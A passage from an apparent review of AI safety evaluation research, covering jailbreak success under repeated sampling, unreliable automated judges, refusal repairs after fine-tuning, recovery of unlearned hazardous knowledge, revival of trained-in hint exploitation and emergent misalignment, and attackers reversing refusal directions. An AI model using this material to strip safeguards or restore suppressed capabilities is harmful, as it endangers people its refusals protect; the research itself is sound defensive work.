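A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 AdvBench requests without a jailbreak. When they asked for one response per request, none of their three judges found a harmful response. When they asked for 100 responses per request at a common randomness setting, a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions found at least one harmful response for 50% of the requests. One of the researchers informally checked responses by reading them and put the figure at about 42%.

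The number of attempts also affects which attack looks strongest. On another model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time with five searches, while DeepInception, which hides requests in layered fiction, succeeded 32% of the time with one attempt. When the researchers gave DeepInception five attempts and the rewriting attack one search, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

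Most tests of repairs give the attacker few attempts. Seth and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same response. The test of SafeThink was stricter because it gave each attack three attempts.

### SafeReAct's test as a worked example

SafeReAct has some of the best published results, with harmful rates of 0% or 1% on four reasoning models. But the test prompts were not independent of those used to develop the repair. Li and colleagues reported results on JailbreakBench and AdvBench after using AdvBench data in the pruning and JailbreakBench results to set the pruning thresholds. The prompts they used to train the models came from a third benchmark, HarmBench.

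JailbreakBench also borrows from the other two benchmarks. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, list where its 100 harmful requests came from:

| Source of the request | Number | Role of that source in SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 18 | Supplied data for pruning |
| HarmBench or the competition set that became part of it | 27 | Supplied prompts for training |
| Written for JailbreakBench | 55 | None |

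Up to 45 of the 100 test requests may therefore have been used directly in building the repair. The number could be lower, because Li and colleagues may have used only part of HarmBench and AdvBench. All 100 requests influenced the choice of thresholds.

The overlap cannot explain the whole result, because a repaired model with at most one harmful answer in 100 must have responded safely to at least 54 of the 55 new requests. Choosing two thresholds on the test set probably made the final figures only slightly better than they would have been on fresh prompts.

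Of the three safety benchmarks, only XSTest has no known role in building SafeReAct. The next table compares harmful rates on XSTest and JailbreakBench.

| Model | JailbreakBench before | JailbreakBench after | XSTest before | XSTest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 33% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| R1-7B | 45% | 1% | 27% | 5% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 0% | 19% | 4% |
| R1-14B | 23% | 0% | 8% | 2% |

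Compared with the other benchmarks, every model's harmful rate on XSTest was lower before the repair and higher after it. We would expect this if the other benchmarks slightly overstated how well the repair worked, although the prompts also differ in kind. If the XSTest figures include its harmless prompts, the rates on the harmful ones alone would be higher. The repair clearly generalises, but perhaps not as completely as one might conclude from the near-zero figures.

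To measure over-refusal, Li and colleagues used a different judge, which searched responses to XSTest's harmless prompts for typical refusal phrases. It would have missed responses that politely avoided the question in other words, so the reported rates of 3% to 4% may be too low.

Li and colleagues wrote in the required NeurIPS checklist that they left out error bars because rerunning all the experiments would take too much time and computing. Reruns would show how much the results vary with the random choices made in training. But they could have calculated the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 100 prompts with one line of arithmetic and no reruns.

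### What zero out of 100 means

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all similar harmful requests. The chance that it answers none of 100 randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.030.

A model with a true harmful rate of 3% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Zero harmful answers in 100 therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3%, not proof that the rate is zero. The same calculation gives these bounds for other test sizes:

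| Number of prompts | Upper bound with no harmful answers | Upper bound with one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

On 100 prompts, the difference between 0% and 1% is one prompt, which could easily be due to chance. SafeReAct's improvement on R1-8B, from 33% to 0%, is far too large to be due to chance.

The bounds assume that the prompts are independent, but AdvBench contains so many near-duplicates that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues used a 50-request subset chosen to avoid them. The last row therefore overstates how much information AdvBench's 520 prompts provide. The bounds also apply only to requests like those in the test, so a perfect score on plain requests gives no upper bound on how often jailbreaks would succeed.

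### How the judge changes the result

The simplest judge looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every other response as harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers and with the Qwen3 judge using StrongREJECT's instructions. They tested eight attacks against three models. The table shows average attack success rates for three of the attacks and for all eight.

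| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to phrase matching and the least successful according to Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to find out why. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help an attacker. The trained classifier was not consistently stricter or more lenient than Qwen3. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues had not validated their Qwen3 judge on this task, so its figures should not be treated as ground truth.

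Phrase matching can make a repair look worse or better than it is. If a repair makes the model break off into incoherent text, as Circuit Breaker tends to, the model would still seem harmful. But a repair that teaches the model to open with a stock apology would seem to work even if a harmful answer followed.

The judge sometimes varies by attack within a single results table. Chhabra and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier for GCG but GPT-3.5 Turbo for TAP and GPTFuzz. SPECTRA's Llama finance model had an attack success rate of 47% under GCG and 0% under TAP, but we cannot tell how much of this gap comes from the attacks and how much from the judges.

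SafeTune's medical Llama-3.1-8B had a refusal rate of 79.5% on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench, but this comparison has the same problem because the two rates also came from different judges. HarmBench's classifier could count an evasive or useless response as safe, while AdvBench's phrase matching could count the same response as unsafe.

The judges may not explain the whole gap, because it was reversed in SafeTune's smaller clinical assistant, which refused 57.5% of HarmBench prompts and 81.5% of AdvBench prompts. Scoring both sets of responses with both judges would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompts.

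### Checking automated judges against people

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four automated judges with human ratings. They ran five attacks, including plain requests with repeated sampling, on four open-weight models and used 100 requests from HarmBench. A StrongREJECT judge first picked out the responses it considered harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The human raters considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but its own counts give 22%.)

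The researchers then tested the other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

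These errors can inflate attack success rates. Schwinn and colleagues correct for them by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. With a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50%, the corrected rate is 30%. In one of their comparisons, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. It generates up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless one by mistake.

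The phrase "coin flip" describes how judges perform on responses that one judge had already flagged, not on ordinary test results. The study left out the clear refusals that make up most of a typical test and are easy to classify. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges with human labels on two other data sets and finds that the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges perform well. The two results are compatible if judges handle clear cases well and borderline ones badly.

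A judge's false alarms matter most when it still flags many responses as harmful after the repair. When it flags none, as in SafeReAct's best results, the only possible errors are harmful responses that it missed. Someone has to read a sample of the responses it marked as safe to find those.

A repair can also change how often a judge makes mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues did not test any defences, but they warn that the incoherent text Circuit Breaker produces may be especially hard to judge. A lower harmful rate after such a repair could partly reflect a change in style.

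### SafeTune's comparison of three kinds of repair

Most papers test a repair on their own fine-tuned models with their own judges. Seth and colleagues instead applied three kinds of repair to the same four combinations of model and training data. For weight arithmetic, they used the basic safety-vector repair. Protected retraining repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, here with SafeGrad, which corrects weight updates that conflict with safety. Unlearning continues training the fine-tuned model, here with negative preference optimisation, which makes examples of harmful answers less likely.

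The table shows the average refusal rate on the seven benchmarks of harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Weight arithmetic | Protected retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
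| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Weight arithmetic did best on the least damaged model, while the slower methods did better on the other three. A developer with a lightly damaged model could therefore reasonably try weight arithmetic first, since it takes seconds instead of hours.

In nine of the 12 cases, the repaired model refused more harmful requests than the original had, so it had gained new refusals as well as recovering old ones. For weight arithmetic, one likely reason is that Seth and colleagues built the safety vector from a reference model with extra training on human preferences.

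A model that refused everything would score 100% in this table. Seth and colleagues acknowledge this and measure refusals of OR-Bench's harmless prompts separately, but the table gives only the rates on harmful requests. These rates also don't measure how a repair affects the model's other skills. In Seth and colleagues' tests, SCRUB, another repair method, reduced accuracy on grade-school maths to zero. SafeGrad raised the 8-billion-parameter model's maths accuracy by 8.9 points and its legal accuracy by 10.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

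The columns do not show which kind of repair is best in general. Protected retraining starts from the undamaged original, while the other two start from the fine-tuned model, and the refusal rates of these starting models differ by up to 64.5 points. Each column also represents a strong method of its kind. Several other forms of protected retraining barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not work well on other model families, where their average refusal rates were 22% or lower.

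Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The tests included 500 fixed jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak but no multi-turn attacks. Seth and colleagues caused all the damage themselves with one training recipe, so the results may not apply to a model that someone else fine-tuned in an unknown way.

### A repair that general tests would have passed

A repair also needs tests from the model's own field. For example, general tests barely detected that SafeTune's credit-risk assistant had lost its fair-lending refusals. Seth and colleagues repaired the model's weights and then added steering while it ran.

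| Version | General harmful requests refused | Fair-lending prompts refused | Responses that appeal to protected attributes | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Weights repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Weights repaired, with steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

On general requests, the final model looked safer than the original. However, 83.3% of its responses still appealed to protected attributes, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning. It also refused no more of the fair-lending prompts than the original did. A team that used only a general benchmark would have concluded that the repaired model was safer than the original.

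The fair-lending test seems to have had only about 24 prompts, since every percentage in those two columns is a multiple of 1/24. If so, the fall in refusals from 8.3% to zero was a change from two refusals to none, which could easily be due to chance. Zero refusals out of 24 is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 12%. The rise in biased justifications, from about 16 responses to 23, is stronger evidence of damage.

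### What a convincing test would include

A developer should test the original, fine-tuned and repaired models on the same prompts with the same judge. Without results for the original, the developer can't tell whether the repair restored lost refusals or added new ones. The prompts should not overlap with those used to train or tune the repair, and some should come from the field the model was fine-tuned for. If a model gave no harmful answers to about 300 distinct requests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers would be about 1%.

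The attacks should include plain requests, fixed jailbreak prompts and at least one adaptive search run on the repaired model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend stating how many attempts each attack gets and giving the unmodified requests the same number. With equal attempts, testers can tell whether an attack succeeds because of its wording or only because it gets more tries. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also compares results under attack with a baseline.

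Two different judges should score the same saved responses, and people should read random samples of those marked harmful and those marked safe. The developer should also measure over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest or OR-Bench and test the skill the model gained from fine-tuning.

If the repair involves training, the developer should repeat it with several random seeds. This would take a lot of compute for a method that runs for hours, but not for SafeReAct or the one-example repair.

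## When suppressed harmful capabilities return

If fine-tuning often hides refusals without deleting them, a developer can hope to restore them with little effort. Unfortunately, harmful capabilities that a developer has tried to remove may be just as easy to restore. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier argument by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive what the wrapper covers.

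Three problems are easy to confuse here. An attacker can remove a model's refusals so that it gives out information it would otherwise withhold. Someone can recover hazardous knowledge that a developer tried to delete. A misaligned behaviour that a developer trained away, such as cheating, can also return. Refusing and cheating are dispositions, or tendencies to respond in a certain way. Hazardous knowledge is a capability, and a model has it only if its weights or its prompt contain the information.

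### Unlearning and the WMDP test

Unlearning is an attempt to take chosen knowledge out of a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals, removal and suppression. Removal means that certain training data no longer influences the weights, and the most reliable way to achieve it is to train a new model without that data. Suppression means that the model no longer produces certain content. Neither guarantees the other, because a model can work out similar content from the rest of its training data, and a model that never mentions a fact may still contain it.

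Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard test for hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, to avoid publishing dangerous information. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to carry out all the steps.

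Li, Pan and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, CUT. It computes a vector v by subtracting the model's activations on "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from those on "You are a novice at" the same subject. Training then minimises

‖M_new(x_hazard) − (M_old(x_hazard) + c·v)‖² + α‖M_new(x_other) − M_old(x_other)‖².

The first term moves activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, and the second keeps activations on other text where they were. Zephyr-7B's score on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. RMU, a closely related method that most later studies use for comparison, instead pushes activations on hazardous text in a random direction.

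Li, Pan and colleagues took two results as signs that the knowledge was hard to recover. Simple probes of the activations did only slightly better than chance, and the GCG attack still failed after 2,500 steps on prompts where it had succeeded in under 50 steps before unlearning. But the GCG test used only one prompt from each of two subjects, and both experiments left the weights unchanged, whereas someone who downloads a model can train it further.

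### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. They measured each neuron's contribution to the old answer as

A = h · ∂P/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. A neuron with h = 2 and a slope of 0.03 contributes +0.06. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. Instead, the larger change in most models was that negative contributions grew. The neurons that supported the answer were still largely in place, and others had learned to work against them.

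They then retrained the models, either on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions or on a tenth of the forgotten facts, and tested them on forgotten facts that were not in the new data. Accuracy had been 0% before this retraining. The table covers five of the seven methods, including SSIUU, which they designed to stop the negative contributions from growing.

| Unlearning method | Llama, ordinary data | Llama, some forgotten facts | Qwen, ordinary data | Qwen, some forgotten facts |
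|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.7% | 68.4% | 63.6% | 52.6% |
| Gradient difference | 33.3% | 48.1% | 23.3% | 27.8% |
| RMU | 14.3% | 52.6% | 23.8% | 42.1% |
| NPO | 18.6% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| SSIUU | 13.3% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% |

The results for ordinary data are less alarming than they look. Yang, Kim and colleagues put the accuracy of random answers at 33%, so a model that had lost the facts and started guessing could produce most of these figures. The clear exception is Qwen after gradient ascent, a method that trains the model to make the old answers less likely. Recovery after training on some of the forgotten facts is better evidence that others had survived.

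Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, also found in hundreds of small experiments that retraining on the forgotten material typically restored it immediately. They suspect that unlearning makes the relevant circuits inactive, and that training can't erase inactive circuits. Their method therefore trains a copy of the model to relearn the material, uses the copy to find what to erase, and applies only the changes that don't harm other abilities. It was 40% better than an earlier method, TAR, at preventing recovery.

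Further training can restore forgotten knowledge even when the new data doesn't cover the forgotten subject. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), similar sentence structure contributes more to recovery than a shared topic does. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why harmless data can do this, but it covers only knowledge gained in fine-tuning, and most hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) report in *Watch the Weights* that steering a model's internal activations has also partly recovered unlearned hazardous knowledge.

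### Two models trained to misbehave

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of misaligned behaviour returning. The researchers trained two kinds of model to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour in several ways, and then tried to bring it back.

One kind of model cheats when a question contains a hint. It was trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a fragment of grading code. The exploit rate is how often the model gives the planted wrong answer when the hint is present, counting only questions it gets right without the hint. It reached 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.9% for Qwen3-4B. The other kind misbehaves without a specific cue. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned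 answers to 29.5% of ordinary questions, a case of the emergent misalignment described earlier.

To suppress the cheating, the researchers could train on 1,000 hinted questions with correct reasoning. The other model had no cue to target, so they used 500 general safety questions with answers by Claude Opus 4.6. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on these examples with gradient ascent and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one the score

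A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for the group. If one of four responses earns +1 and the others −1, the good response scores about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four cheat, the scores give no guidance. This may be why GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, which still had an exploit rate of 74.8%.

The researchers' own method, PEARL, adds harder starting points to GRPO. They saved responses in which the model misbehaved, cut them off at random points, and had the model continue from these partial responses as well as from the plain prompt. Rewards depend only on the continuation, so the model learns to recover after it has begun to misbehave. Another method, Prefix-SFT, uses the same starting points but trains on fixed correct continuations.

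### How much of the misbehaviour came back

He, Jiang and colleagues tested for reactivation by training the suppressed models on either more of the original bad data or 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. The next table gives exploit rates for the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B. A dash means they give no figure for that combination.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples | After 6,000 ordinary examples |
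|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Gradient ascent left the rate at 44.7%. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the rate to 0.6%, but accuracy on hinted questions also fell, to 0.7%, so it had mostly broken the model.

On GPT-OSS-20B, ordinary training roughly doubled the exploit rate under each of the three methods tested, to 11% or 12%. This may be a partial return to the model's normal behaviour rather than a revival of the planted one. Before anyone taught it to cheat, its exploit rate was already 26.1% because it sometimes relied on the hints. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary training left every method's rate between 4.0% and 5.2%, and removed the cheating that GRPO had failed to suppress. PEARL was not always the most durable method. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary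 fine-tuning held up better after 2,000 bad examples, probably because its training examples targeted the hints directly.

For the model with emergent misalignment, the researchers also tested three methods designed for that problem. Inoculation trains the model on the insecure code with a prompt that tells it to be malicious, and SGTR trains the model to recognise its own writing. The secure-code method is the re-alignment method that Wang and colleagues developed at OpenAI. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after further training on insecure code.

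| Suppression method | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, never misaligned) | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| Gradient ascent on misaligned answers | 32.1% | 12.7% | 14.2% | 23.1% |
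| Inoculation | 3.4% | 9.3% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| SGTR | 5.2% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 25.7% |
| GRPO after brief fine-tuning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Most studies of reactivation lack a control like the first row. If suppression had only hidden a fully formed misalignment, we would expect bad data to bring it back faster than the original model acquired it. In most rows it came back more slowly. The bad data may therefore have taught the misbehaviour again instead of uncovering it, although the suppression training could also have added some resistance.

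Training on ordinary reasoning data did not revive this behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers fell further, from 3.6% to 0.9%, under ordinary fine-tuning and stayed below 1% under GRPO and PEARL.

PEARL's advantage does not seem to depend on the judge that supplied its rewards, since three other judges also ranked it best. Much of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from reinforcement learning in general. When GRPO sampled as many responses as PEARL and skipped the brief fine-tuning, its rate after 18,000 bad examples was 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for PEARL. The tests used ordinary questions, so they might miss misalignment that appears only with certain prompts, which Dubiński and colleagues found even after inoculation.

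Longer training can also defeat other defences. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for preventing emergent misalignment by constraining a model's activations at one layer during fine-tuning. It worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment gradually returned with prolonged training.

### Where the parallel with refusals breaks

When unlearning leaves facts in the weights, it mainly adds a tendency not to produce them. Light training can undo this tendency, much as it undoes refusals, so a good score immediately after suppression is weak evidence of how long the suppression will last.

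The parallel fails when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Teaching a disposition takes little information. One example was enough to restore refusals in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and 2,000 examples of insecure code were enough to misalign a model that had never been misaligned. Removing a harmful disposition therefore gives limited protection, because someone can teach the model a new one with little data. But a model needs facts to answer a question about a virus's mutations, and a small change to its activations cannot supply facts it never learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise states that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability that an open-weight model never had. The user has to teach the model that capability or put the information in the prompt.

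It also follows that losing refusals is less dangerous in a model that knows little of use to an attacker.

### Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, so pretraining is the natural stage at which to keep hazardous knowledge out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology terms. Their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of hazard-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

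The filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaker helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. Developers of biological models also rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, but that nobody had tested how well such filtering resists tampering in biological models.

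Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents:

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text).

Here ℓ is the model's prediction error, η is the usual step size and c is a multiplier, set to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. This step increases the error by adding the gradient, which ordinary training subtracts.

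To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted the papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table shows how many million tokens this took. Token filtering hides individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
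| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, restoring the suppressed capability took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with filtering alone, and DETER's advantage grew with model size. But that fine-tuning used 2.09 million tokens, only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, so an attacker could easily do it. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method eventually failed and that the trend may not continue in larger models or with truly hazardous subjects.

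These figures seem to conflict with the 300 million tokens that filtered models withstood in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers used models of different sizes and different tests. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, while answering WMDP questions requires specific facts. In *DETER*, the largest model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions at the end of the attack, long after it had caught up on PubMed text.

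One of Glarou and Jaggi's side experiments shows that testing a model before fine-tuning can be misleading. An optimiser keeps running statistics about recent gradients. When pretraining and suppression shared these statistics, a 224-million-parameter model appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge than when the statistics were separate. Yet it needed less fine-tuning to recover that knowledge, and it lost much more of its knowledge of biology.

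### Moving knowledge into removable parts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate hazardous knowledge in a finished model, because pretraining a large model again is expensive. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

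REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. Extra losses train the router to send each kind of text to the right group. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model. The developer can release this reduced model to the public and give authorised users the full one.

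The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions at different stages. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without life-science material.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
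| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The last row is the main result. Qwen3.5 with ordinary RMU started at 44.1% and returned to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning. REX did better because the router sent most related text to the new experts, so the developer removed the relearned knowledge by deleting them. On cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 scored 27.3% after fine-tuning, close to guessing. REX also lowered general knowledge from 82.4% to 78.7% on the biosecurity version, with much of the loss in biology and health.

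However, that result depends on the developer fine-tuning the model before deleting the experts. The fourth row covers the case where someone downloads the public model and fine-tunes it. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 then returned almost exactly to their scores from before the RMU step. Fine-tuning restored the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but not what the developer had removed by deleting experts, even though the new data contained no life science. In Gemma 4, only part of the suppressed knowledge returned. An attacker who trained on hazardous text would probably recover more.

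## Whether attackers can reuse the repair methods

A weight change that strengthens refusals will often weaken them if someone applies it in the opposite direction. ROSI and SPECTRA, the two repairs that strengthen a refusal direction, both reverse an attack by Arditi and colleagues, who showed that removing this direction from a model's weights makes the model answer harmful requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues present ROSI as the opposite approach, and a diagram in their paper shows that adding the refusal direction reinforces safety while subtracting it removes safety. Chhabra and colleagues likewise write that SPECTRA builds on the attack "in the opposite direction".

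Other repair methods can also work in reverse. Adding a safety vector moves a model towards its safety-trained version, and subtracting it moves the model away. Zhang and colleagues found that the one-example repair and harmful fine-tuning push the weights in nearly opposite directions. The introductory demonstration in SafeTune deliberately removes refusals from a small Qwen model, which refused all four test prompts before the change and none afterwards. Seth and colleagues call this a diagnostic rather than a repair, and they left the harmful output out of the paper.

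### What each repair would give an attacker

The possible value to an attacker depends on what the defender produces along the way.

| What the defender produces | Examples | What it gives an attacker | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | ROSI, SPECTRA, steering | The internal signal to weaken | The model's weights |
| Safety vector | RESTA, EnchTable | A weight change to subtract | Weights of a compatible model |
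| List of safety neurons | MSCP, NLSR | The places where refusal is concentrated | The model's weights |
| Unsafe surrogate | RESTA, EnchTable | A model that already answers harmful requests | A copy of the surrogate |
| Examples of refusals | One-example repair | Almost nothing | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Monitor or side network | SafeThink, HyperSafe | A way to learn what the check misses | A copy of the component |

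People who only send messages to a hosted model cannot change its weights or activations, so a refusal direction or a list of neurons is useless to them. A copy of the monitor could help them, because they could test privately which disguised requests it fails to flag. Customers of a fine-tuning service can change the model's behaviour, but only through the examples they submit.

The rest of the table matters mainly for open-weight models. Hadley (2026), the director of Tech Against Terrorism, points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that a developer cannot recall such a model after publishing it. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model without SafeThink or HyperSafe.

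Defenders' options also depend on their access to the model. Seth and colleagues recommend protected retraining to developers who control the fine-tuning, and weight arithmetic to those who have a finished model and compatible references. Developers who cannot edit the weights must rely on steering and run-time filters. Attackers often need less access than defenders. For example, SPECTRA requires the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, while removing refusals requires only the model under attack.

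### How much risk a repair paper adds

A reversible method may add almost no risk if attackers already have an easier one. The attack behind ROSI and SPECTRA has been public since 2024. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, describe how quickly it became routine, with community tutorials and automated tools that run on a consumer graphics card and require no expertise. They cite an audit of public repositories that found more than 8,600 open-weight models whose safety behaviour someone had modified. More than half were in a format suited to home computers, and people had downloaded them tens of millions of times. Many attackers can therefore download a modified model instead of making one.

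Fine-tuning was already cheap in 2023, when Qi and colleagues demonstrated an attack that used only ten examples. An attacker therefore learns very little from a paper on strengthening refusals.

A repair method could help attackers if it showed how to remove refusals with less damage to a model's other abilities. But existing attacks leave little room for improvement. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents. Steering against refusal lowered refusal rates from 29–85% to 0–3%, and GPT-OSS-120B then completed up to 73% of the harmful tasks. The models largely kept their general knowledge, accuracy in calling software functions and knowledge of hazardous procedures.

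The danger therefore depends much more on what open-weight models can do than on papers about repair methods. Muhamed and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models are about three months behind the most advanced models on average. If that is right, someone who removes refusals from a leading open-weight model gets roughly the abilities that the best closed models had a few months earlier.

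### Lists of neurons and unsafe surrogates

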